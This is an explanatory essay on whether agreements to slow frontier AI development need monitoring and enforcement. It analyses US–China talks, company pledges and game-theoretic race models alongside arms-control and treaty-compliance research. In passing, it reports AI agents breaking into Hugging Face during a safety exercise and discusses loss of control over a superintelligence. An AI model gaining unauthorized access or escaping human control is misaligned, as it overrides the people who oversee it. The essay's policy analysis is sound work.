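# When agreements between AI developers and states need monitoring and enforcement

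## What AI companies and governments have agreed, and what enforcement means

Agreements to restrain AI are promises by the developers of the most capable AI systems, or by states, to slow some part of the work, open it to outside checks or leave certain decisions to humans. Most current agreements are voluntary, and no court can order a party to keep them. How much that matters depends on what a party would gain by breaking its promise, whether the others could detect the breach, and how they could respond.

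On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model until at least January, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from data. Within hours, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of Anthropic's rival OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published an essay in favour of limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. If both companies want a slower pace, it is not obvious why they would need inspectors or threats to make them slow down.

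Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. A company that wants everyone to slow down can still lose by slowing down alone. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies said in a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier", that every company and every country faces pressure not to slow down on its own, and that the tools for coordinating do not exist yet, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Not everyone wants to slow down. Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, responded to the two essays at a forum in Hong Kong by arguing that China should not hold its AI industry back needlessly, as DonanımHaber reported in *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in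 yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*.

### Who promises what to whom

In September 2026 Altman said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to admit embedded evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). These independent experts work inside a company with an employee's access, so they could check things that a rival never sees. But the matching promise covers only inspection and does not limit the speed of AI development. A company that removed its evaluators would owe its rival nothing, and the rival would most likely feel free to do the same.

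Six technology companies have signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement with the Trump administration on internal safety controls. According to CNA, they agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to aim for an independent board committee to review compliance by 31 January 2027. The auditor or the committee might well find a breach, but the accord gives the government no power to fine anyone for it.

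The United States and China set up a dialogue on AI in September 2026 and agreed to create a channel for warning each other of incidents. The published text does not limit what either country may build. There is therefore little to inspect, and it would be hard to name a breach other than failing to warn the other country of an incident.

### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

American and Chinese officials had already met in Switzerland in 2024. Participants told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Jake Sullivan, the US national security advisor at the time, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Even so, the two countries agreed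 in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

China's commerce ministry described the first session of the new dialogue as part of the eighth round of economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The formal announcement came a few days later, after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two official texts, which are nearly identical. Both provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese State Council calls them the "AI Dialogue".

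The two governments differ more in how they describe the dialogue's purpose. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented it in November as a practical safety measure that would prevent misunderstandings, let each side warn the other promptly of serious incidents and spread good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Beijing gives the dialogue a smaller role. Asked whether it would be a sufficient framework for global AI governance, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China wants the United Nations to be the main channel, and described talks with Washington as part of a wider relationship of "strategic stability", Xinhua reported in *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

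The incident channel has hardly any rules so far. InfoCom noted in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) that the White House announcement gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely trigger would be an AI agent (a system that acts on its own over many steps) gaining unauthorized access to computers in either country. Agents running on OpenAI models had already broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Triolo added that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling the other side.

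Progress since September has been modest. The Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the United States and China had set their next session for 27 November. Neither government appears to have published an account of that session by early December. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two presidents plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي*.

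Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows, VOA reported. He still sees some use in them as a confidence-building measure, a step that reduces suspicion without limiting what anyone can do. That seems about right, judging by the public record. The dialogue may make a later agreement on restraint easier to reach, but it is not one yet.

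### Monitoring, verification, enforcement and deterrence

People often speak of "enforcement" when they mean several different things.

- **Monitoring** is collecting information on what the parties do.
- **Verification** is judging from that information whether a party complies with the agreement.
- **Enforcement** is changing payoffs so that violation does not pay: by a penalty, by withdrawal of benefits or by ending one's own restraint.
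- **Deterrence** is preventing an act through the expected response to it.
- A **self-enforcing agreement** is one that each party prefers to keep, given how the others would respond, with no outside authority.

Each of these can exist without the others. For example, two bakers, Ruth and Karim, whose shops face each other, might agree to stay shut on Sundays.

Ruth lives above her shop and writes down every Sunday whether Karim's lights are on. This is only monitoring, because he may just be cleaning the ovens and she draws no conclusion about whether he broke the agreement. Suppose instead that she never looks out of the window, but a customer shows her a receipt from Karim's till dated on a Sunday. She can now judge that he broke the agreement, so she has verification without monitoring. If she does nothing about it, there is no enforcement.

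Enforcement can also work without anyone watching, judging or threatening. Suppose the landlord of both shops wants the Sunday rest to last and shuts off the gas to the ovens every Saturday night, so that opening on Sunday no longer pays. Deterrence needs even less, since a false belief can be enough. Karim stays shut because he believes that Ruth would answer a Sunday opening by halving her prices. She could not afford to and never would, but his belief keeps the shop closed, at least until he finds out.

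Finally, Sunday trade may barely cover the wages, and both bakers may want the day off. Their agreement is then self-enforcing, and neither has to watch or threaten the other. An agreement can also be self-enforcing when one baker wants to break it. Karim might badly want to open alone, but hold back because Ruth would see it and open every Sunday from then on. The bakers then watch each other and respond to violations themselves, without a landlord or a court.

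By these definitions, the White House Accord provides for monitoring by the auditor and some verification by the board committee, but no formal enforcement. The US–China channel would provide only the information each government chose to report about itself. OpenAI's essay of 30 November also leaves out enforcement. Altman and Brockman did not say what would happen to a company that broke the limits they propose, while Amodei asked Congress for a regulator that could block dangerous models, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*.

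### Players, payoffs and Nash equilibrium

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a simple way to analyze whether an agreement will hold. The **players** are the parties making the choices, here two companies or two states, A and B. Each can either show restraint by complying with the agreement (for example, by pausing a line of research) or advance. A **breakout** occurs when one player advances, usually in secret, while the other shows restraint. A **payoff** is a number that ranks an outcome for one player based on everything that player cares about, including revenue, security and the risk of a disaster that would hurt both players.

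Two players with two choices each make four outcomes, and four letters cover them.

| | B shows restraint | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **A shows restraint** | A gets C, B gets C | A gets S, B gets T |
| **A advances** | A gets T, B gets S | A gets R, B gets R |

Each party gets C if both show restraint and R if both race. If one party breaks out alone and the other doesn't respond, the first gets T and the second, which is still holding back, gets S. These values can differ between the parties. For example, a company that is far behind may value a breakout much less than one that is a month behind the leader.

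People disagree about what belongs in the cells. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the same four outcomes, under other names, to examine the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches the most competent humans in every cognitive field. Advocates of racing assume that whoever controls AGI first gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. This assumption raises T and lowers S. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner could dominate so completely. They also argue that racing brings catastrophic risks, such as preventive war and loss of control over the AI, which would fall on the winner as well and so reduce both T and R. They warn against reading much into the particular numbers in such a table, because only their order matters.

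A **best response** is a choice that gives a player its highest payoff, given the other player's choice. A **Nash equilibrium** is a pair of choices that are best responses to each other, so neither player can gain by changing only its own choice. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium if C is at least as high as T for both A and B. Mutual racing is an equilibrium if R is at least as high as S for both. An equilibrium need not be good for either player, and the same table can have more than one. Different rankings of the four payoffs produce different games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game.

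The table assumes that each player chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, but real developers and governments can watch each other, wait and respond. Monitoring matters because a party that breaks out gets T only until the other side notices and resumes its own work, at which point both are racing. Penalties change the table more directly, by lowering the payoff from a breakout.

When the two companies asked on 30 November that everyone slow down, they revealed that they prefer C to R. Their request does not show how they rank C against T, which decides whether a company would keep its word if it could cheat without a response, or S against R, which decides whether it would hold back while a rival raced. Anthropic's delay is some evidence on how it ranks S and R, since the company acted before any law obliged it to. The evidence is weak because the delay is six weeks so far, OpenAI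 had recently delayed work of its own, and Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research inside Anthropic continues, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

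## When shared interest is enough

Two parties that would both rather hold back together than race each other can still end up racing. Whether their agreement needs enforcement depends on whether each would prefer to race or hold back if the other holds back, and which it would prefer if the other races.

Scholars of international relations worked out most of this for states during the Cold War. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) argued that each of five conditions makes cooperation more likely when no authority stands above the parties: exploiting the other side brings less gain (a lower T), being exploited does less harm (a higher S), mutual cooperation brings more benefit (a higher C), mutual conflict is worse (a lower R), and each side expects the other to cooperate. Arthur Stein (1982) and Duncan Snidal (1985) drew the practical conclusion that agreements tend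 to hold on their own when they only coordinate what the parties already want to do, but need surveillance and some response to violations when they ask each party to pass up a gain from cheating.

### Five orders of the four payoffs

| Game | Order of payoffs | What each party does | What restraint needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony | C above T, S above R | Holds back whatever the other does | Nothing |
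| Assurance, or stag hunt | C above T, R above S | Does what it expects the other to do | Evidence of what the other will do |
| Prisoner's dilemma | T, C, R, S in descending order | Races whatever the other does | Detection and a response |
| Chicken | T above C, S above R | Does the opposite of the other | A response other than racing |
| Deadlock | R above C | Prefers a race to the agreement | There is nothing to enforce |

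When the parties' interests are in harmony, each would hold back even if the other raced. An agreement may still help them settle what counts as holding back, but inspectors would cost money without changing either party's behavior.

In the stag hunt, named after a story of Rousseau's, two hunters can catch a stag only if both stay at their posts, while either can catch a hare alone. Both prefer half a stag to a hare, so neither has any reason to cheat a partner who stays put. But a hunter who suspects that the other has gone after a hare does better to go after one too. In AI development with these payoffs, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, and fear alone can move the parties from restraint to racing. Monitoring helps here by reassuring each party that the other is holding back, and it need not lead to any punishment.

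In the prisoner's dilemma, reassurance makes things worse if anything, because a party that is sure of the other's restraint can defect and collect T, the payoff for defecting while the other cooperates. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, separately discusses the ability to tell cooperation from defection. That ability is necessary here but not sufficient, because if an inspector finds a breach and nobody reacts, the cheat still gets T. Someone has to reduce the gain from defecting, and where the parties deal with each other repeatedly, the victim can do this by ending its own restraint.

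In Chicken, two drivers head straight at each other, each hoping the other will swerve. The victim of a breakout would rather hold back than race too, because a second racer makes a bad situation worse. The threat "If you race, I will race" is therefore not credible, and whoever commits first has the advantage. An agreement in this game needs another penalty that the victim would be willing to impose, such as economic sanctions.

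In a deadlock, at least one party would rather both sides race than both show restraint. That party might sign an agreement for appearances, but inspections would not give it a reason to want one. Gao Wen's argument that China should not hold its AI industry back needlessly could express this preference, or it could equally be an adviser's bargaining position before a negotiation.

### An illustration: how bad a catastrophe has to be

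The following numbers are an illustration and nobody's estimate. Two equally strong sides can each race or hold back. Winning is worth 1, sharing the benefits 0.5 and losing 0. A catastrophe costs each side L, measured in the same units, so that L = 3 means a loss three times as large as the gain from winning. The probability of a catastrophe is zero if both hold back, 0.15 if one side races and 0.25 if both do. A lone racer wins unless there is a catastrophe, and two racers have even chances. The four payoffs are then:

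- C = 0.5
- T = 0.85 − 0.15L
- R = 0.75 × 0.5 − 0.25L = 0.375 − 0.25L
- S = −0.15L

| L | C | T | R | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.125 | −0.15 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.40 | −0.375 | −0.45 | Assurance |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | −0.875 | −0.75 | Harmony |

A party that breaks out against a restrained rival gains 0.35 before counting the damage (0.85 instead of 0.5) and takes on an expected loss of 0.15L. The gain and loss are equal at L = 2.33, where the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game. A party that joins a race already under way gains 0.375 and adds ten percentage points of risk, for an expected loss of 0.10L. These are equal at L = 3.75, above which the game is harmony.

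C is higher than R in every row. Even at L = 1, both sides would be far better off if neither raced, but both race anyway. A request for a slower pace, like the one Anthropic and OpenAI made, could be sincere in all three games.

A party still needs evidence about the other's intentions after crossing the first border. At L = 3, a party that holds back gains 0.10 if the other also holds back and loses 0.075 if the other races, so it should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 43 percent likely to do the same. This threshold is 83 percent at L = 2.5, just past the border, and 13 percent at L = 3.5. The amount of inspection needed can therefore differ greatly between two assurance games.

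No value of L produces chicken with these probabilities, but chicken can arise if a second racer adds more danger. If the chance of catastrophe when both race is 0.40 instead of 0.25, the payoffs at L = 2 are T = 0.55, C = 0.5, S = −0.30 and R = −0.50, which is chicken. A deadlock arises if one side is confident enough. With the chance of catastrophe back at 0.25, a leader that expects to win a mutual race nine times in ten, and sets L at only 0.5, gets 0.55 if both sides race and 0.5 if both show restraint.

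### Which game is the AI race?

The formal dispute goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster. A team gets 1 for its own success, 0 for a disaster and 1 − e for a rival's success, where e is enmity on a scale from 0 to 1. At full enmity, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

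If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level, s, equals its lead over the runner-up (the gap) divided by the enmity, e. To overtake the leader, the runner-up has to cut its own safety level to just below s − gap, which is then its chance of a successful AI if it wins. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The leader can raise its safety level until these two values are equal, which gives s = gap/e. With a gap of 0.3 and maximum enmity (e = 1), the leader's safety level is therefore only 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent.

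This is a prisoner's dilemma in which each team chooses from a range of safety levels instead of two options. When two bitter rivals know neither their own capability nor each other's, and μ = 1, each settles on a safety level of 0.5 and can expect a payoff of 0.25. If both took full precautions, each could expect 0.5, but either would then gain by reducing its precautions slightly. Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements that would let the teams move away from this equilibrium. Such an agreement would need enforcement because, by the definition of an equilibrium, it would require each team to do something other than its best response.

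Armstrong and colleagues also found that more information can make the race more dangerous. With two bitter rivals and μ = 2, their formulas give a zero chance of disaster if neither team knows any team's capability, including its own. The chance rises to 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and to 42 percent if each knows both. From that 42 percent, halving the enmity lowers the chance to 23 percent, while increasing the number of teams from two to five raises it to 67 percent. The added danger comes from knowledge of capability, which an inspector would not reveal by reporting only whether a company had kept its promise. In practice, though, one inspection may well reveal both compliance and capability.

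The pessimistic result depends a good deal on the value assigned to a disaster. In the model, a disaster and a bitter rival's success are both worth 0, so a team about to lose would be no worse off if a disaster happened. This corresponds to setting L at zero in the illustration above.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the assumptions of those who advocate an American race to superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. These advocates believe that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. They also assume that states are rational, understand this and care mostly about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman accept these assumptions for the sake of argument and derive from them three dangers of such a race.

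War is one risk of a project to gain a decisive military advantage through AI. An advantage over a nuclear power is decisive only if it defeats that power's ability to retaliate, so a nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its existence. The rival might attack data centres and chip factories before the project finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war small. A state could avoid this risk only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project, or believed they could win the race themselves.

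The danger of losing control also follows from the advocates' own premises. The advantage is decisive only if capabilities grow extremely fast, since other states could otherwise keep up, and control is hardest when growth is that fast. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also threaten the state that built it. Even if the system stayed under control, whoever controlled it would hold unmatched power at home, probably more than a liberal democracy could survive.

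Katzke and Futerman conclude that states prefer mutual restraint to racing and will race only if they believe others will. They call this a trust dilemma, also known as an assurance game. On this view, a state needs little more than proof that its rivals have no superintelligence project.

The argument about war supports this conclusion less well than it seems to. T is the payoff from a breakout to which no one responds, so the risk of a preventive strike does not lower it. If a state holds back because it fears a strike, deterrence keeps it in the agreement, and it might well break out if its rivals could not or would not attack. Only the other two dangers lower T. One of these, the concentration of power, threatens the country as a whole, but the few people who would end up with the power might count it as a gain.

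Katzke and Futerman also think that inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI, because such a project would be separate from the rest of the economy. That may be true of a secret state laboratory, but it doesn't describe Anthropic and OpenAI well, since both train their most capable models largely to sell them.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach the same game by changing the payoffs one step at a time.

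| Step in the argument | C | T | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A mutual race brings severe risks | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| The winner may not dominate the others | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the second row, a mutual race has become much more dangerous, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Restraint becomes an equilibrium only when T falls to the level of C, which depends on doubting that winning is worth so much. The last row is an assurance game because C rises when the parties work together on safety and deterrence slows development. But this high C cannot show that cooperation would work without enforcement, because it already assumes that cooperation works.

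Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want both verification and enforcement, and don't claim that shared interest alone would be enough. They want these even more if racing is more attractive than they think. Enforcement would have to be very strong and possibly sensitive to rather small violations, and they found few concrete proposals for such enforcement.

If the parties are in an assurance game, what each side believes about the other matters as much as what it wants. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and point out that the United States has repeatedly loosened its own controls on chip exports to China. But if American leaders act on the belief that a race is under way, China may feel it has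 to start one. Evidence about what the other side is doing could prevent this, though it would do little to stop a party that wants to break out anyway.

### Four worlds in one model

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint without peer review, try to say when each of these games applies. Two states, a leader and a follower, each choose to race or to pause. The outcome depends on:

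- the capability gap between them, Δ, which is zero if they are equal;
- the winner's advantage, W, from 0 (the loser does just as well) to 1 (the winner takes everything);
- the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, relative to a safe win worth 1 (this is L in the illustration; the preprint uses the letter C);
- technological uncertainty, σ, which makes the result of the race depend less on who was ahead.

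A state that pauses takes full precautions and causes no catastrophe if it wins. A state that races moves faster, but if it wins there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe for everyone. Each state has two thresholds for L, one for when its rival pauses and one for when its rival races. If L is above the relevant threshold, the state pauses. The leader's threshold when the follower pauses is

L = [W / (1 − s)] × [1 − exp(−B)] × P − 1

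where s is the safety level of a racer (0.85), P is the leader's chance of losing when both make the same choice, and B = (1 − s)/σ measures the speed gained by cutting safety. When the follower races, the leader's threshold becomes

L = [sW / (1 − s)] × [exp(B) − 1] × P − 1

The follower's thresholds have the same form, with its own and larger chance of losing in place of P.

Four "worlds" come out of this. In Preemption, a mutual race is the only stable outcome. In Trust, a mutual race and a mutual pause are both stable, as in the assurance game. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races. In Safe Harmony, both pause. With σ = 0.1, the formulas give these ranges of L:

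| Setting | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gap, W = 1 | below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | none | above 8.86 |
| No gap, W = 0.7 | below 0.81 | 0.81 to 5.91 | none | above 5.91 |
| Gap of 0.1, W = 1 | below 2.79 | 2.79 to 4.31 | none | above 4.31 |
| Gap of 0.2, W = 1 | below 1.35 | none | 1.35 to 3.56 | above 3.56 |

A smaller winner's advantage helps throughout because losing hurts less. More uncertainty also helps. With σ = 0.2 and no gap, Trust begins at 0.76 and Safe Harmony at 2.16.

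The gap has a less regular effect. Roussel and colleagues describe Preemption as the rule when the two states are nearly level, and in their formulas the worst point is slightly away from exact equality. At L = 2, two equal states could keep a pause if they trusted each other, but with a gap of 0.1 they could not, because the follower would race even if it knew its rival was pausing.

These thresholds depend on a 15 percent risk from racing, which Roussel and colleagues assume on the basis of surveys of AI researchers. Median estimates of the chance of human extinction are often around 5 percent, while between 38 and 51 percent of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of comparably bad outcomes. None of these figures measures how much riskier racing is than pausing, which is what the thresholds depend on, and Roussel and colleagues assume that a pause removes all the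 risk. If racing carried a 5 percent risk, two equal states in a winner-takes-all race would leave Preemption at L = 2.93 instead of 1.59.

"Pause" also has an unusual meaning here, because when both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence safely and wins. Even in the model's best case, two equal states in a winner-takes-all race each have an even chance of being subordinated to the other. A moratorium that kept both from building superintelligence would have a different payoff, which might be better or worse.

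Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is limited but growing. They cite polls, open letters by researchers and the safety institutes that several governments have founded since 2023. These are decent evidence that more people take the risk seriously, but much weaker evidence of how the leaders of the two states rank C and T. Rendall and colleagues find that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would do what people want.

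### Why a shared danger may not be enough

An agreement to prevent a catastrophe that would be bad for everyone doesn't need enforcement if every party believes that breaking the agreement alone would leave it worse off than complying, and if each is confident enough that the others will comply too. These conditions can fail in several ordinary ways.

The parties may disagree about the risk. In the illustration at L = 5, suppose both sides agree on how bad a catastrophe would be, but one accepts the original probabilities and the other thinks a catastrophe is only a third as likely. The cautious side still sees a harmony game. For the optimist, T is 0.70, C is 0.5, R is 0.04 and S is −0.25, which is a prisoner's dilemma. The optimist races, and the cautious side does not follow, because racing too would lower its payoff from −0.75 to −0.875. A party is therefore less likely to race in response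 the more it fears a catastrophe.

Such disagreement is likely. Rendall and colleagues expect that even parties trying to act responsibly will differ over what is safe, so the least cautious one may decide for everybody. They cite a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Experts cannot agree on the probability of losing control of AI, so it would be surprising if companies and governments did, especially since the optimists among them have more to gain.

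A party may also think that it can race safely even though others can't. If a company puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 percent when it races alone, its T is 0.99 − 0.01L. C would then be lower than T unless a catastrophe were at least 49 times as bad as winning is good. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a version of this argument for the United States in 2024, saying that a healthy lead would let it use some of the extra time to work on safety.

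Rendall and colleagues object that the plan assumes China would not attack first and Washington would spend its lead on safety. They also point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home. These are good reasons not to follow the plan. But a government acts on its own estimate of T, so one persuaded by Aschenbrenner would have a reason to break out even if he were wrong.

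Fear of losing causes a different problem. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind a rival, much as some people in the Cold War said "Better dead than Red". The illustration treats losing as worth 0, which understates the harm if the winner can dominate everyone else. If losing is instead worth −3 and L = 5, C and T do not change, so neither side wants to break out against a restrained rival. But S falls to −3.30 and R only to −2.00, which turns harmony into an assurance game where each side has to be 76 percent sure that the other will hold back before it does the same. Punishment would not solve this problem, because the parties lack good evidence that nobody else is racing.

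Finally, the leader and the follower may face different games. In the model by Roussel and colleagues with a gap of 0.2, W = 1 and L = 2, the follower has a 12 percent chance of winning if both pause. Racing alone raises that chance to 38 percent and, even after accounting for the added danger, raises the follower's expected payoff from 0.12 to 0.21. Knowing this, the leader still prefers to pause, because its expected payoff is 0.51 if it pauses and 0.45 if it races. Mutual restraint therefore breaks down even though the leader wants it and is willing to pause alone. Threatening to resume the race would not deter the follower, which can work out that the leader would rather pause.

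Other assumptions reverse the roles. In the illustration, a lone racer is certain to win if there is no catastrophe, however far behind it started. Suppose that the leader would win a mutual race four times in five, and that L = 2. The leader then faces a prisoner's dilemma and races. The follower faces a game of chicken and holds back, because joining the race would bring it −0.35 instead of −0.30. If a leader can pause and still expect to win, the follower is the party that most needs monitoring. But when a pause gives victory to whoever keeps racing, the leader has the stronger reason to break the agreement, and the follower cannot credibly threaten to race in reply.

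## What a good record of compliance shows about the need for enforcement

Governments keep most of the treaties they sign and rarely punish each other for breaking the rest. Whether this suggests that companies and governments could restrain AI without penalties depends on why governments comply. A government may keep a treaty because it wants to, because it fears the response to a breach, or because the treaty requires little of it, and its compliance record looks the same in each case.

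### The managerial view

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued that most breaches are problems for the parties to solve together, and that punishing them is usually misguided. Political scientists call this the managerial view. It assumes that states generally tend to comply, a claim they admit nobody can verify. It is unclear, for instance, how to weigh Iraq's respect for its border with Turkey against its invasion of Kuwait.

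Chayes and Chayes have practical reasons for assuming that states tend to comply with their agreements. Officials don't have time to recalculate the costs and benefits of every obligation, so they follow the rule unless something important has changed. Negotiations on arms or pollution can take years, and ministries, legislators and industries argue over what they could accept before anyone signs. A treaty that survives this process will usually suit the countries that have to keep it. If countries constantly break a treaty, Chayes and Chayes suspect that the original bargain ignored somebody's interests, a problem that punishment would not fix.

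They attribute most other breaches to vague terms, lack of capacity, or the time that change takes. The 1972 treaty on missile defenses, for example, required early-warning radars to stand on the "periphery" of a country's territory. The Soviet Union put some of them up to 400 kilometers from the border, and a lawyer could defend that placement because the term was vague. Lack of capacity hindered compliance with the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Four years after governments signed it, only about half the members had fully reported their use of these chemicals. Most of the others were developing countries that lacked the necessary expertise, which a fine would not have provided. And if a treaty requires a whole industry to change, early figures can look like evidence of cheating when the work has only begun.

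Chayes and Chayes therefore recommend better procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more transparency. A government whose conduct looks suspicious has to explain itself, and the other parties examine its excuses until it must either comply or openly defy the treaty. This happened with another Soviet radar, at Krasnoyarsk, 700 kilometers from the nearest border. The Soviet government called the radar a space-tracking station, but after years of argument it admitted the breach and agreed to remove it.

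The United States stayed in the treaty throughout this dispute, but it linked the matter to progress on further arms agreements. Withholding a benefit until the other side complies is a form of enforcement. Chayes and Chayes accept coercion in egregious cases like this one, but they think such cases are rare.

They also think a treaty can survive a fair amount of noncompliance, much as a speed limit survives drivers who exceed it by ten miles an hour. How much it can survive depends on how heavily the parties rely on one another to comply. In an AI agreement, a late incident report would probably do little harm, but one undetected breakout could decide a race. An agreement to pause would therefore be dangerous if it tolerated as much noncompliance as most treaties can.

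### Shallow treaties and easy music

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) agree that compliance is high and enforcement rare. But they argue that this doesn't show enforcement is unnecessary, because governments choose which treaties to sign and tend to choose ones they can keep.

They compare this to a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music teaching have done harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75 percent less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She counts the mistakes, finds few in either district and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces, such as Haydn instead of Mahler. A count of mistakes means little unless she also considers how difficult the music was.

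For treaties, the equivalent of difficulty is **depth**, meaning how far an agreement makes the parties depart from what they would have done without it. If a country was going to cut its pollution by 28 percent anyway, a treaty that requires a 30 percent cut is shallow, and the country will probably comply without any threat of enforcement.

Nobody can observe what a country would have done without a treaty. Downs and colleagues suggest estimating it from the situation when the parties signed, or from the trend in the preceding years. They call both estimates crude.

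### Why deeper agreements can need more enforcement

Downs and colleagues illustrate the connection with a model of two countries that each charge a 100 percent tariff unless they cooperate. A treaty cuts both tariffs by the same amount. Each government benefits when the other opens its market but would rather keep its own protected, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. If one government cheats, the other abandons the treaty, and both return to the 100 percent tariff for a set number of periods. Each government values a benefit in the next period at 95 percent of the same benefit today (a discount factor of 0.95).

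Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a 5 percent tariff cut. Longer punishments sustain deeper cuts, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than 37.19 percent. Two governments that wanted to halve their tariffs could not rely on this threat, because each would gain more by cheating once than it would lose from the collapse of the treaty.

The limit exists because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefit as cuts get deeper. By the approximate formula in the paper's appendix, doubling a small cut roughly doubles what each side gains from cooperation and roughly quadruples what it could gain from cheating. At a discount factor of 0.95, a government that loses the treaty forever gives up 19 times the treaty's benefit per period, but if the treaty is deep enough, the gain from cheating can be larger still.

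The punishment has to match the cheat's gain, which may be very different from the victim's loss. A company that broke a pause to get a month ahead might do its rival enormous harm and gain little itself, or the reverse. A penalty based on the harm could then be much larger than needed to deter the next breach, or much too small.

The numbers depend on assumptions about tariffs, so they can't be used to estimate how long an AI pause could last. A deeper agreement also doesn't always tempt parties to cheat. In an assurance game, even a complete halt to capability research would need no punishment. But when a party would gain from being the only one to break an agreement, its compliance with an easy agreement is poor evidence that it would comply with a harder one.

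### Evidence from arms, oil and trade

Many Cold War arms agreements were shallow by this standard. The SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972 froze the number of land-based intercontinental missile launchers while the United States was building none. Its successor, SALT II, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 percent.

The later START and INF treaties are harder to explain in this way. START cut warheads by about 40 percent and INF eliminated a whole class of missiles in Europe, though neither treaty made much provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues concede that some deep agreements exist without enforcement, but question whether these two are examples, since the Soviet system that would otherwise have built the weapons was disappearing. They may well be right. But if every deep treaty that held without enforcement is later judged to have been shallow, no case could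 count against the theory.

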